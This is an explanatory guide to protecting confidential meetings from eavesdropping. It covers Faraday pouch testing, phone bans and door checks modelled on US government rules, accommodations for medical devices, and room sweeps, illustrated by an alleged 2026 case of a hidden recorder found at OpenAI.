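Blaze considers 80 or 90 dB of attenuation plenty unless the phone is within a few feet of a mast's antenna. The OffGrid and Mission Darkness pouches met that standard at every frequency. The EDEC Window pouch performed well up to 3 GHz, but its attenuation dropped sharply above that, and a second sample behaved almost identically. Blaze suspected that small gaps in the Velcro closure caused the drop, which would fit the slot formula.

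Heavy-duty aluminium foil was the least predictable. Careful folding sometimes gave about 90 dB of shielding, but the same technique gave only 50 dB on the next attempt, with no visible difference. Opening the foil to check the phone also breaks the seal, so nobody can test a wrapping and then use it.

Tests with real phones have produced worse results. Katz, Mislan and colleagues (2012), in *Results of Field Testing Mobile Phone Shielding Devices*, put twelve phones in six commercial shields up to 500 feet from mobile masts, then called and messaged them. The shields failed in 53 percent of the tests. Text messages got through most often, in 57 percent of attempts. The best shield, a rigid chest, still failed a few times. Testing this close to highway masts is harsh, and phones and pouches have changed since, but a company with a mast on its office roof faces much the same conditions.

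Lennox-Steele and Nisbet (2016), in *A forensic examination of several mobile device Faraday bags & materials*, tested five bags with six phones. Only EDEC's Black Hole bag blocked every cellular and Wi-Fi call. In an earlier test by Katz and colleagues, a bag of the same name let through about six in ten of the voice calls made immediately after closing it. EDEC may have improved the bag since then, but the distance to the mast could explain the difference equally well. Results also depend on the phone. Another bag in the 2016 test blocked every cellular call to a Samsung Galaxy S5 and none to a Galaxy S3, so an organiser can't assume that a pouch that works with one visitor's phone will work with another's.

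These tests leave out some of the radios in current phones. Blaze's measurements cover the lower 5G bands but stop at 6 GHz. Most of the band added by Wi-Fi 6E is above 6 GHz, and so are the ultra-wideband signals that phones use to measure short distances, at roughly 6.5 and 8 GHz. The fastest 5G services use frequencies above 20 GHz, where a gap of several millimetres can be half a wavelength. Signals at these frequencies travel poorly through walls, which limits who could receive a leak.

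Independent measurements of closed pouches at these frequencies are scarce, and sellers' claims need careful reading. According to MOS Equipment's *Do Faraday Bags Block 5G?*, an accredited laboratory tested the fabric in the company's Mission Darkness pouches, but a fabric test does not measure leakage through a pouch's flap. The company also concedes that laboratory tests are a limited guide to performance around 5G networks. Privoro's *Vault™* (2024) claims at least 100 dB "across all frequencies" for a rigid phone enclosure, based on the company's own 2020 test. The US military is trying out shielded bags with a Navy SEAL team, but DoW STED Program's *Faraday Signal Blocking Bags* lists no results.

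### A shielded phone can still record

Blaze points out that even a perfect pouch can't stop a malicious phone from recording sound while it is inside and sending the file after it comes out. An hour of compressed speech takes up 7 MB, which a phone uploading at 10 megabits a second could send in six seconds. If software on the phone first turned the speech into text, the file would be closer to 55 kilobytes.

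The pouch only delays this leak. A few hours' delay might protect a bid that a company is about to submit. It would be little help with Wednesday's training method, which should stay valuable for a year, or with Friday's software flaw, unless the engineers could fix the flaw before anyone opened a pouch.

Shielding also does not stop every kind of signal. *MAGNETO* (2018) showed that slowly changing magnetic fields from a computer could reach a phone inside a Faraday bag.

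To stop a recording, a container has to block sound. Ordinary speech reaches a phone a metre away at a sound level of about 60 dB, and the electrical noise of a typical phone microphone is equivalent to about 30 dB. A box would have to reduce the speech by roughly 30 dB to bring it down to the level of that noise, and by more to be safe, because software can recover some words from a noisy recording. A layer or two of fabric reduces sound by only a few decibels.

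A sound-insulated box needs heavy walls and a lid that seals all the way round, since sound also leaks through gaps. Some products also play masking noise next to the phone's microphones. People without such a box have used kitchen appliances instead. A commenter on Schneier's *Testing Faraday Cages* (2021) recommends a hotel minibar over a microwave oven, saying that a fridge's insulation muffles sound far better than a microwave's metal walls and that a microwave's door seal works properly only at the oven's cooking frequency. Both points are plausible, but the commenter gives no measurements, and a fridge is not a reliable radio shield either.

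The table compares the options for a phone that may be infected.

| Where the phone is | Can it record the meeting? | Can it transmit during the meeting? | What the organiser has to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a pouch on the table | Yes | Not if the pouch works | The pouch's condition and closure, each time |
| In a sound-insulated box in the room | Only if the box leaks sound | Yes, unless the box is also shielded | How much speech gets through the box |
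| In another room, out of earshot | No | Yes, but it has no speech to send | That the phone is there |

Leaving phones in another room is the best choice for almost every meeting. It costs nothing, it doesn't depend on the seam of a pouch or box staying tight, and a receptionist can answer an urgent call. A box that blocks both sound and radio signals makes sense in places without a suitable second room, such as a hotel suite or a rented house.

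A pouch is mainly useful for hiding a journey, if the owner seals the phone inside before the trip starts. For the visitor from the airport, whose trip is probably not secret, leaving the phone at reception is enough.

### Testing a pouch or box

Shielded pouches wear out. Pušić, Šaravanja and Malarić (2021), in *Electromagnetic Shielding Properties of Knitted Fabric Made from Polyamide Threads*, cleaned a silver-coated clothing fabric ten times and found that it lost 8 to 14 dB of shielding, depending on the frequency and the cleaning method, from only 15 to 24 dB when new. Under a microscope they saw breaks in the silver, some of which they attributed to mechanical stress rather than to the solvent. Phone pouches don't need washing, but folding the same flap several times a day also stresses the coating.

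Some pouches withstand wear, though. For Auto Express' *Best Faraday bag car key signal blockers 2026*, testers tumbled car-key pouches 1,200 times to imitate 18 months of use, and the winner blocked every signal before and after. Some others leaked when the testers overfilled them or closed them badly. Car keys use different frequencies from phones, but overfilling a pouch is a problem for both.

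The usual way to test a pouch is to put a phone inside and call it, as the security journalist Micah Lee suggests in *Some Thoughts on Faraday Bags and Operational Security*. If the phone rings, the pouch has failed. Blaze warns that a phone may stay silent because the nearest mast is far away, and the same pouch could fail somewhere else. He prefers to put an Apple AirTag, a small Bluetooth tracking tag, in the pouch and see whether an iPhone can find it and set off its alarm.

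The distance between phone and tag makes a big difference in this test. If the tag transmits at 0 dBm and the phone needs -95 dBm, which are typical values for Bluetooth, an alarm that stays silent with the phone a metre away means the pouch provides at least about 55 dB of attenuation, while silence at 10 cm means at least about 75 dB. The test covers only Bluetooth's frequency, around 2.4 GHz, so the EDEC Window pouch would probably pass it despite being much weaker at 6 GHz.

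A short acceptance test can make up for some of these limits:

1. Ask the seller for the attenuation in decibels of the closed pouch, at each frequency that matters. "Blocks all signals" is not a measurement.
2. Seal a tracking tag inside, hold the phone within 10 cm and try to sound the alarm. Ignore any location on the map, which may be an old one. Repeat this five times, with different people closing the pouch.
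3. Seal a phone inside, close to a Wi-Fi access point that uses 5 or 6 GHz, and send it messages over Wi-Fi. Turn the pouch to face different ways. In an informal test of two commercial sleeves and a homemade one, the blogger stiankri, in *Faraday Shield Effectiveness*, found that position and the way the flap was closed both affected the result, and that 5 GHz was the signal most likely to get in.
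4. Call and text the phone for two minutes, in the building where people will use the pouch. Repeat with several models and mobile networks.
5. For a box that is supposed to block sound, start a recording on a phone, close the lid and talk normally from the nearest seat. Play the recording back at full volume through headphones. If anyone can make out a word, the box has failed.

Staff should repeat the tag test every month and after any damage. They should replace a pouch if the lining is cracked, frayed or worn through at the fold, or if the flap no longer lies flat. A message received while the phone was sealed is also a warning sign. A burst of messages just after the phone comes out is normal, and so is a low battery, because a phone that loses its network increases its transmitter power to search for one.

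Phones should have their screens locked, and preferably be in a thin plastic sleeve, before they go into a shielded pouch or box. Katz and colleagues found that the conductive lining of some shields pressed buttons on touchscreens at random, and in a couple of cases the phone made a call.

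## Keeping personal devices out of the room

Leaving phones in another room works only if everyone does it, including visitors who forget that their watches have microphones and executives who are expecting a call. Organisers need a routine that everyone knows in advance and someone enforces. The US government offers the most detailed public model.

### What governments ban

The strictest US rules apply in SCIFs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, holds all of these rooms to the same requirements under Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*. The details are in ODNI's *ICD/ICS 705 Tech Spec*. The July 2021 version covers any device with a radio transmitter, microphone, camera, recorder, data storage or USB connection, and sorts devices by risk.

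| Risk | Type of device | Examples | When the official responsible for the SCIF may admit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Cannot record or transmit | Calculator, receive-only pager | Without further precautions |
| Medium | Can record or transmit, but someone can physically disable those functions | Voice-only mobile phone, tablet | After precautions have reduced the risk to low |
| High | Can record or transmit, and is difficult or impossible to make safe | Smartphone, camera, anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | If the government or a contractor owns it, the use is official and precautions have reduced the risk to low |

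These rules don't seem to allow employees to bring in their own smartphones. ODNI prohibits all personally owned devices in SCIFs outside the United States. If someone takes an approved device abroad and leaves it unattended, it can't go back into a SCIF.

ODNI updated its SCIF standards in 2025, and all US SCIFs must meet them by the end of 2028. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) says the main changes concern radio shielding and protection against unintended signals from equipment. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) says a visitor to a secure area would notice little unusual except the locks, the heavy doors and the absence of personal devices.

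Many government secrets are less restricted, and staff discuss them in other rooms. *Use of Mobile Devices within Secure Spaces* (CNSS, 2017), a directive from the Committee on National Security Systems, covers mobile devices in those rooms, whoever owns them. The Pentagon issued its own policy in May 2018. Officials had considered banning phones from the whole building, where more than 25,000 people work. They instead banned phones wherever classified information is present (Baldor, 2018, *Pentagon adopts new restrictions on cell phones*). Staff can still use their phones in corridors, courtyards and ordinary offices.

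According to Baldor, the Pentagon policy covers self-powered portable devices that can transmit wirelessly. Read literally, that would not cover a voice recorder that can't transmit. A company would do better to copy the SCIF list, which includes recorders and storage devices as well as radios.

Political offices have imposed bans too. In January 2018 the White House barred staff and guests from using personal devices anywhere in the West Wing. *White House Staffers Banned From Using Personal Mobile Phones* (Davies, 2018) reports that some aides objected that their families would not be able to reach them, since their work phones did not support text messages. In Britain, Theresa May reportedly banned Apple Watches from Cabinet meetings in 2016 for fear that Russian hackers would listen through them. *Here's Why the U.K. Is Banning Apple Watch from Cabinet Meetings* (Reisinger, 2016) bases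 this on a newspaper report with unnamed sources. The Cabinet had already banned iPhones. A ban on anything able to record, store or transmit would not need updating for new products, as a ban on named products always will.

### From invitation to exit

The invitation should state the rule, so that nobody learns of it at the door. It could read:

> Please leave these at your desk or in the lockers by reception: phones, watches, earbuds, smart glasses, trackers, laptops and anything else that can record, store or transmit data. If your glasses contain electronics, bring an ordinary pair. If you use a medical device, tell the security desk two days before the meeting. You don't need to explain your condition. Your family can reach you through reception.

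If only the most sensitive meetings carry this notice, anyone who can see the company's calendars can pick them out. It is safer to attach the notice to the room and send it for every meeting there.

A few electronic items can come in. The Pentagon exempts car keys and similar fobs that store and transmit very little, and a company will usually have to allow its own door badges. The list of exemptions should be short enough for the person at the door to remember.

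The Pentagon requires storage for personal devices outside every secure room. Lockers are better than an open tray, where any passer-by could tamper with the phones of everyone who knows the secret. The lockers also need to be out of earshot, because a phone just outside an ordinary office door may pick up a raised voice. To test this, someone should set a phone to record, leave it in a locker, talk loudly in the meeting room and play the recording back.

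Pentagon staff must switch their devices off before storing them. Thousands of people there do this at all hours, so it reveals little about any one meeting. In a small company, switching phones off could reveal that a meeting is taking place, so phones stored out of earshot should stay on.

A former congressman says in Digital Trends' *Republicans tried to bring phones into the SCIF room* that a SCIF in the US Congress has "a guard out front". A company can give the job to one named person, who must be able to turn away even the chief executive. This person asks everyone the same question about devices and stays until the door closes. The same person should be there after each break, because people collect their phones to check messages and then walk back in with them.

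For urgent calls, a receptionist can take a message and knock on the door. A receive-only pager, which ODNI places in the low-risk group, is safer than an ordinary desk phone in the room. ODNI presumes that a telephone it has not approved can transmit sound from the room even when nobody is using it. Parents of small children and staff on call for emergencies are most likely to need a pager.

The DoD Inspector General (2025) describes a more elaborate arrangement. When Pete Hegseth became US defence secretary, he asked for access to his personal phone from his Pentagon office, where phones were not allowed. Staff left the phone outside and ran a cable from it to a keyboard, mouse and monitor inside. They said they installed the system in February 2025 and that officials had removed it by late April. The inspector general never saw it in use and could not determine whether it met the security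 requirements. A company should not copy it. If the monitor had a built-in microphone, for example, an infected phone might be able to pick up sound from the room through the cable.

### When someone brings a phone in anyway

If a phone turns up during a meeting, people should stop talking while someone takes it outside. The organiser should note whose it is, when it came in and what people said while it was in the room, and assume that everything they said may have leaked. If anyone has reason to suspect spyware, nobody should restart the phone, because a restart can erase the traces. The phone can stay switched on in a shielded pouch until a specialist examines it.

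People who get permission to take a device into a SCIF must accept that officials may seize and examine it, and that the government will not pay for any damage or lost data. Nextgov's *Pentagon cracks down on personal mobile devices* (2018) reports that officials can inspect an unapproved phone found in a classified space for photographs and recordings. Its owner may face a fine, discipline, or the loss or delay of a security clearance. A private company usually can't search an employee's own phone without consent, so it should take advice on local law and ask people to agree to have their phones examined when they join a sensitive project.

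A company also has good reason to be gentler about honest mistakes. Someone who finds a phone in his jacket halfway through a meeting should say so at once, and he is less likely to do that if he could be fired for it. A company does better to reserve discipline for people who hide a device or keep forgetting.

The rule is hardest to enforce against powerful people. In October 2019 a group of Republican members of Congress, led by Matt Gaetz, pushed into a closed hearing in a SCIF, allegedly with phones. The committee members had followed the procedure and left their own devices in boxes outside. Some of Gaetz's group posted on Twitter about being in the room and later said their staff had sent the messages. A reporter wrote that another Republican, Mike Conaway, had collected the devices. According to Digital Trends, the hearing could not resume until someone had swept the room for electronics.

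### Medical devices and wearables

Some people need a device with them to protect their health or to follow the meeting. ODNI's directive *Electronic Medical Devices* sets out how the intelligence agencies handle these cases. It dates from 26 April 2024, according to ATARC's *How to Enable the Secure Workforce of the Future* (2024). The directive covers devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved and that can collect, store, send or receive data.

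Agencies must make every effort to approve the device a person first asks for. The person has to apply before bringing it in, and at least two officials review the request, one from security and one who understands accessibility. They must answer within 30 days, or sooner if the case is urgent. Approval normally lasts at least a year. If they refuse, they must give reasons that a non-specialist can understand, and the applicant can appeal once.

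Hearing aids are a difficult case because they contain microphones. They generally don't store speech, so the main danger is a Bluetooth link to a phone. The wearer can turn off wireless for the meeting if the hearing aid allows it, and the paired phone should stay well out of Bluetooth range. The remaining risk is small compared with the harm of excluding someone who can't hear without hearing aids.

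Insulin pumps and glucose sensors usually have no microphone, but many sensors send their readings to an app on the wearer's phone. Taking away that phone may silence the alarm that warns of dangerously low blood sugar. Some manufacturers sell a separate receiver that can replace the phone, and some pumps take readings directly from the sensor. The organiser should agree on an arrangement with the wearer beforehand. Nobody should ask the wearer to remove or disable the pump or sensor at the door.

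A pacemaker can't be left outside the room, and the security equipment may be a greater hazard than the pacemaker. ODNI requires agencies to mark areas that could interfere with medical devices. Checkers should offer people with implants an alternative to a metal detector.

Breast pumps can also have wireless connections. Digital Trends mentions a woman who said she was struggling to get permission to take one into a SCIF. A pump without a radio avoids the problem, and so does providing a private room nearby and a long enough break.

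People wear watches and fitness trackers mostly for convenience. ODNI does not treat personal fitness devices as medical, although an agency can approve one as an accommodation for a disability or on a clinician's written advice. The Pentagon allows trackers that have no camera, microphone, Wi-Fi or cellular connection. That rule is reasonable, but the person checking devices has to know every model. For an occasional meeting, it is easier to exclude anything that needs charging and allow ordinary watches.

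Earbuds for music stay outside, but some people use earbuds as hearing aids. In 2024 the FDA authorised software that lets Apple's AirPods Pro serve this purpose for people with mild to moderate hearing loss. A checker can't tell by looking whether a wearer needs them, so anyone who does should apply in advance and get the same treatment as someone with conventional hearing aids.

Smart glasses can hold a camera, microphones, storage and a radio in an ordinary-looking frame. Some people have prescription lenses in theirs and can't read the whiteboard without them, so the invitation should mention bringing a regular pair. A visitor who arrives without one could sit near the board or postpone the briefing, but should not keep the smart glasses on.

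AI wearables such as pendants, pins and wristbands are the clearest case for a ban, since many are designed to record and transcribe their owner's conversations. No device setting makes one suitable for a secret meeting. Someone who relies on one as a memory aid can use written notes instead, which the organiser keeps with the project's other papers.

A company can handle all of these cases with one rule. It should grant an exception only when a person needs the device for health reasons or to take part, and no less risky device would work. One person responsible for security and one responsible for accessibility should approve each exception in writing, specifying the device, the rooms and an end date. They should not share the medical details. If they can't accept the device, the company should change the meeting, perhaps by briefing the person separately or leaving out the most sensitive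 part.

### Checking at the door

An organiser can trust people, look at them, search them for metal or listen for radio signals. Each method misses something different.

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Honour system | Devices that people remember and are willing to give up | Forgotten devices and hidden ones |
| Visual check | Phones in hands, watches, most earbuds | Anything in a pocket or bag, and smart glasses that look ordinary |
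| Metal detector | Most phones, switched on or off | Tiny recorders and memory cards, if the detector is set to ignore coins and keys |
| Wireless detector | Devices that are transmitting | Devices that are off or only recording, and phones between transmissions |

The honour system costs nothing and is enough for many meetings, but people forget. Graham Dugoni, who runs the pouch company Yondr, says that most organisations that come to him have already tried it. The Independent's *Phone bans are spreading across the US workplace* (2026) quotes him as saying that a policy on paper "is not the same as a phone-free environment". Dugoni has a commercial interest, but there is independent evidence that physical storage changes behaviour. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* used sales records from the largest pouch provider to compare US schools that adopted lockable pouches at different times.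 Phone use fell substantially, judging by phone location signals and teachers' reports. Disciplinary incidents rose in the first year, so a company that starts enforcing a rule should expect some friction.

Lockable pouches suit schools because the aim there is to stop people looking at their phones. The identity-checking company ID.me uses them for about 290 support staff, who keep the pouches with them and can still hear urgent calls. Since sound passes through the pouch, the phone's microphone can probably still pick up what its owner says.

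A metal detector can find a phone even if it is switched off or has no battery, but it also reacts to keys, belts and metal implants. People have to empty their pockets, and someone has to check the cause of every alarm. Lowering the sensitivity speeds up the queue but makes it easier to bring in a small device.

Wireless detectors can work throughout a meeting without anyone having to queue. They are radio receivers that pick up cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals, and a system with several receivers can estimate where a signal comes from. They are good at catching devices brought in by mistake, such as a smartwatch someone forgot to take off. But a phone in the next office can set off a false alarm, and an idle phone in the room may not transmit for minutes or longer. The detectors can't pick up a phone in airplane mode with its Bluetooth off, or a voice recorder with no radio, even while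 it is recording.

The US Defense Department decided to use such equipment after Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, leaked classified documents in an online chatroom. On 30 June 2023 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, ordered tighter controls at the department's secure facilities, including monitoring SCIFs for electronic devices, according to PBS NewsHour's *Pentagon plans to protect classified information with tighter controls after documents leak*. Monitoring would not necessarily have stopped Teixeira, who had carried documents out on paper.

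The department set a deadline of 30 September 2024 for the work on detection. Techopedia listed the obstacles as the number of rooms, the difficulty of integrating new systems and a shortage of money. There is little public evidence of how many rooms now have detectors. The Washington Examiner opinion article *SCIFs can't protect national security from unauthorized wireless devices* argues that without detectors the government underestimates how many devices get in, which is likely because unnoticed devices are not counted.

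The ban was still in force in December 2025, when the DoD Inspector General treated the 2018 memo as current policy. STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2025), from the same month, tells inspectors to check that nobody is using unauthorised phones or laptops near classified systems. The Pentagon policy also provides for random inspections, which the building's law enforcement officers conduct, according to Stars and Stripes' *Mattis won't ban cellphones from Pentagon*. For SCIFs in general, ODNI's 2021 specifications list detection equipment as an optional precaution.

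A company can start with lockers and a person at the door, and add a wireless detector if people keep bringing in devices by mistake. Searching people with a metal detector makes sense when the organiser has good reason to fear a hidden recorder, as at Friday's briefing on the software flaw. The company should tell staff about the search in advance and apply it to everyone.

### How much imperfect compliance helps

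A ban can be useful even if some people forget it. Suppose 15 people attend a meeting, and each has a 1 percent chance of owning a phone that an attacker has compromised. If everyone brings a phone, the chance that at least one compromised phone is in the room is:

1 − 0.99^15 ≈ 14%

Now suppose that each person leaves the phone outside with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others and of whether the phone is compromised. The chance that a given person brings in a compromised phone drops to 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 percent, and the chance for the whole group becomes:

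1 − 0.999^15 ≈ 1.5%

The ban has cut the risk of exposure to spyware by about nine-tenths. An organiser might still think the rule is failing, because someone will have a phone at most meetings (the chance is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79 percent). Raising compliance to 99 percent would reduce the risk to about 0.15 percent.

The 1 percent figure is only illustrative, and the assumption of independence can fail because senior people are both attractive targets and the most likely to insist on keeping their phones. Suppose one of the 15 is an executive who always brings a phone that has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, while the other 14 behave as before. The risk under the ban is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.999^14, or about 11 percent. Without a ban, it would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.99^14, or about 22 percent, so the ban removes only about half of the risk instead of nine-tenths. Persuading the executive to leave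 the phone outside would reduce the risk more than improving everyone else's compliance.

The calculation also fails for an insider who means to record the meeting, because it assumes that people bring phones by accident one time in ten, and the insider will bring one every time. If each of the 15 people has a 1 percent chance of planning to record, the chance that at least one will try is again 14 percent, even if the honest people comply perfectly.

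The organiser can lower that figure only by inviting fewer people or finding the hidden device. A search that catches half of those who try reduces the chance that a recorder gets through to 1 − 0.995^15, or about 7 percent. A wireless detector may add almost nothing, because a careful insider will keep the radio off. The ban does help in one way, because anyone caught with a device has to explain it. Where phones are normal, an insider can record with one lying on the table.

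### What the routine costs

Handing in a phone and collecting it again might take four minutes, including the queue. If the 12 researchers from Wednesday's review met 50 times a year, the total would be:

12 people × 4 minutes × 50 meetings = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours

That is one working week a year for the whole group, or 3 hours and 20 minutes per person. Even at $500 an hour, this time costs $20,000, which is small compared with the value of an unpublished training method that rivals could use. It takes less time if people leave their phones on their desks, because then they don't have to queue.

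Estimates are much larger for people who work without a phone all day. Fong (2019), in *Smartphone Bans are Taking a Toll on the Federal Workforce*, cites a survey which found that the average government worker lost 52 minutes of productive time a day. Fong runs Privoro, which sells equipment for securing phones in places that would otherwise ban them. The figure also does not apply to an hour-long meeting. His other complaints are more relevant, since people in a meeting can't look up a document or agree on a date, and they worry about a sick relative. The organiser can print the documents, put a paper calendar on the wall and make sure somebody answers the phone at reception.

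## Finding hidden recorders and soundproofing the room

Door checks can stop people from carrying a recorder into a meeting, but someone may have hidden one in the room the day before. US prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer did this in September 2026. Even without a hidden recorder, speech can leak out through a gap under the door or a window that faces the street.

### The recorder behind the television

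On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive meeting room at one of the company's San Francisco buildings. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper, and OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company confirmed the discovery and said it had called the FBI and dismissed an employee.

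On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He faces up to five years in prison on one federal Wiretap Act count of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications. He has not stood trial and is presumed innocent. His defence asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

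Nobody filmed the installation because the room had no camera at the time. Gioino (2026) reports in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that, according to the FBI's affidavit, cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. ABC News reports a half-dozen occasions. On 28 September he was allegedly near the room from 2:18 pm to 6:30 pm. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there.

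After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room. The FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the footage shows him planting the device, but OpenAI had found the recorder five days earlier. The same day, he allegedly left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder, which they removed.

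It is still unclear whether the recorder behind the television captured any conversation. OpenAI copied its memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files. The company and the Justice Department have described the contents as encrypted, but Gioino notes that the affidavit says only that they "may have been" encrypted.

Prosecutors have since made broader allegations. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators say they found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. The report does not link these recordings to the device behind the television. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) adds that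 prosecutors allege Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is less reassuring about a microphone than about a stolen laptop, because those three categories don't include a training method that someone explains aloud.

### The dispute over motive and bail

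Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying. In an October filing, prosecutors left open whether Alfozan wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both. They cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail as a flight risk.

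The defence applied again in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), the defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete.

On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan had to put up half the money, and three friends guaranteed the rest, Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports. Tse was ruling on whether Alfozan would return for trial and did not decide whether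 he had planted the recorder.

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia still gave him a reason to flee. The court set a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer says he is complying with all the conditions, according to Focal News.

### Why a phone ban would have missed it

Neither the Justice Department's account nor OpenAI's statement explains why anyone looked behind the television. The department writes only that "OpenAI personnel discovered" the recorder. OpenAI said its AI models helped it understand the device and trace it to an employee after the discovery. Staff may have found the recorder in a routine search, during a repair or by luck, so the case does not yet prove that searches work.

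The case shows the limits of collecting phones. Even if every executive had left a phone, watch and earbuds in a locker, the recorder would still have been in the room. The man accused of planting it was not invited to the meetings, so the person checking devices at the door would never have met him. A USB port can also power a small device indefinitely, so nobody would have had to return to change a battery.

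The affidavit also describes how he allegedly chose the room. About six weeks earlier, according to Gioino, he asked an internal AI productivity tool which rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. If a company reserves one room for sensitive meetings, any employee who can see the calendar can work out where to hide a microphone. The company should restrict who can see those bookings, and protect the room between meetings as well as during them.

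### What a sweep can find

A sweep is a technical and physical search of a room for surveillance devices. Professionals call this work technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM). No single instrument finds every device, so a good team combines several methods.

The most useful method is a visual search. Searchers turn over furniture, lift ceiling tiles, unscrew socket and switch plates, and compare the room with photographs from an earlier search. They would find a recorder in the back of a television this way, but they can miss a microphone inside a wall or inside an object that looks as if it belongs there, such as a phone charger of the same model as the one it replaced.

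To find devices that transmit, the team scans the radio spectrum with a sensitive receiver, which cannot detect a recorder that has no radio. The team compares the signals in the room with those outside the building, since a signal that is much stronger indoors probably comes from indoors. A bug that uses Wi-Fi or the mobile network is harder to pick out from ordinary traffic. Some bugs store sound during the day and send it at night, and others transmit only when they detect speech, so the team should monitor for hours while playing a recording of conversation.

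A non-linear junction detector can find electronics that are not transmitting or are switched off. It sends out a radio signal and picks up reflections at two and three times the signal's frequency. The junctions inside transistors and chips reflect strongly at twice the frequency, while corroded metal tends to do so at three times. An operator moves the detector slowly over every surface, usually within a few tens of centimetres. The detector reacts to ordinary electronics as well as bugs, so a television will set it off whether or not a recorder is plugged into the back.

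Searchers inspect wiring separately because a bug can draw power from a cable and send sound along it. They trace each cable to both ends and check every device on the network against a list of approved devices. A thermal camera may show a warm spot from a powered device behind a panel. These checks don't find a recorder with its own battery, and an approved conference microphone running an attacker's software will still match the list.

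Most of these ideas would not have worked against the Great Seal bug, which predates the modern instruments. In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States, which hung in his residence for seven years. The carving hid a small metal cavity with a thin membrane and an antenna, but no battery, wires or electronic components. When Soviet operators beamed a radio signal at the building, the antenna reflected it. Speech moved the membrane, which changed the reflection, and a receiver outside could turn those changes back into sound.

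The device was an inert piece of metal unless someone was beaming a signal at it, and earlier searches of the house had found nothing. Technicians located it in 1952. George Kennan, then the ambassador, later described dictating aloud in his study during the search so that the listeners would keep operating. A modern junction detector would probably have missed the device too, because it contained no semiconductors.

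The table compares how well each method would find several kinds of device.

| Device | Looking | Radio scan | Junction detector | Power and network check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder plugged into a television | Yes, if someone looks behind it | Not if it only stores sound | No, the television masks it | Yes, if it covers every port |
| Battery-powered recorder under a table | Yes | Not if it only stores sound | Yes | No |
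| Transmitter inside a wall socket | Only if someone opens the socket | While it is transmitting | Perhaps | Probably |
| Device like the Great Seal bug | Only if someone opens the object | Only while someone beams a signal at it | Probably not | No |
| Hacked conference microphone | No | Probably not | No | Perhaps, from unusual traffic |

A company's own staff can search a room by eye, using a torch, a screwdriver and photographs to compare it against. Electronic detection instruments take training to use, and a cheap "bug detector" from an online shop mostly reacts to nearby phones and Wi-Fi. It makes sense to hire specialists for a new building, after building work, or when there is a specific reason to suspect a bug. Whoever books them should do so from another location, because an eavesdropper who hears about the sweep can switch the device off or remove it.

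### How long a clean result lasts

The results of a sweep for hidden recorders go out of date as soon as somebody enters the room unsupervised. In an ordinary office, that may be the same evening, when the cleaners arrive.

Suppose that someone plants a recorder at a random time and takes it away later, and that the company sweeps at regular intervals. If the recorder is in place for less time than the gap between sweeps, the chance that a sweep happens while it is there is:

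chance = days in place / days between sweeps

The OpenAI recorder was allegedly in place for about two days before staff found it. A sweep every 90 days would have had a 2 percent chance of falling within those two days, a monthly sweep about 7 percent and a weekly one about 29 percent. These figures assume that the searchers never miss anything and that whoever planted the recorder doesn't know the schedule, though an insider may be able to look it up.

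A quick look before every sensitive meeting protects much better against this kind of device. One person checks behind the television, under the table and at each socket, and compares what is there with photographs. If each check takes two minutes and the group meets 50 times a year, the checks take 100 minutes a year. They would miss a device inside a wall, but building one into a wall takes longer and leaves more traces than plugging it in.

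The room should stay locked between meetings, with an electronic record of who opens it. Someone should accompany cleaners and repair workers. Numbered seals that break when peeled off can go across socket plates and the back of the television. A broken seal shows the next person searching the room where to look, although the seals don't keep anyone out.

A camera can also help, as the footage from 5 October suggests. It is better placed in the corridor, pointing at the door, than inside the room. A camera that films the table can also film the whiteboard, and anyone who breaks into the security system will see what is written on it.

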